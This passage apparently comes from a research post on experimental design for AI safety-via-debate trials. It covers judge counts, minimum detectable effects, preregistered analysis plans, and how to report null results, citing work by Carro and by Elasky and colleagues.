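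Extra debates can't make up for a shortage of judges. If debate's benefit varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial with 19 judges has a minimum detectable effect of at least 6.4 points, however many debates they judge. With 100 judges and 200 stories, and a benefit that varies by that much between judges and also between stories, about 2,120 judgments per method would be enough to detect a 5-point benefit. Each judge would then complete about 42 sessions across both methods, all on different stories (own arithmetic).

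A power calculation made in advance helps only if it covers the comparison that matters. Carro and colleagues did one, but it was for detecting an interaction between five protocols and two kinds of prior belief, assuming a conventional "medium" effect. In a simple comparison of two methods with accuracy near 50%, an effect of that size would be a difference of about 25 percentage points. Their comparison of debate with consultancy had a minimum detectable effect of about 21 points (own arithmetic), twice the benefit that earlier trials had found.

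### What to fix in advance

Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish a dated plan that settles at least the following:

- The baseline. To learn whether arguments help, they need a group that sees quotations chosen by both sides. To learn whether debate improves on a single adviser, they need consultancy, and they have to decide how often the consultant is wrong.
- The smallest effect of interest. This should reflect what else the same money could buy, such as more judges per question. If a vote among several judges adds 4 points for the same cost, a debate that adds 3 is not worth using.
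- The judge pool. The plan should state how many judges there will be, how the researchers will recruit and train them, and when they will exclude someone. Members of the research team should not judge.
- The analysis. It should name one primary comparison and a rule for when to stop collecting data. The model should treat judges and stories as random effects and let the benefit of debate vary across both, since a model that only allows for better judges and harder stories can still give an interval that is too narrow.

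The plan should also record how many points of benefit supporters and critics of debate expect, with a spread. Supporters may object that no affordable trial is a fair test. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* argued that debate needs the same investment as its competitors before anyone can expect competitive results, and called it "tricky to derisk". That may be true of training AI systems through debate, but a supporter who believes it about human judges too can predict a small benefit with a wide spread. Their view would then lose little credibility from a null result and gain little from a positive one.

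Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They identified this pattern in five pairs of models after seeing the results, so they call it a hypothesis, which others could test. They also warn that it doesn't carry over cleanly to debates in which the experimenter assigns the positions. A trial with human judges would need its own version of this condition.

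A report of a null result should state how large a benefit the result rules out. Elasky and colleagues do this for the two pairs of models that showed no gain, describing the results as "no debate lift larger than ~3–5 pp" rather than as no effect. They derived that range from the minimum detectable effects, 3.3 and 4.6 points on their accuracy measure. The upper ends of their confidence intervals, 3.7 and 3.1 points, are a more direct measure of what the data rule out. For the first pair, the data allow a benefit slightly larger than the minimum detectable effect.
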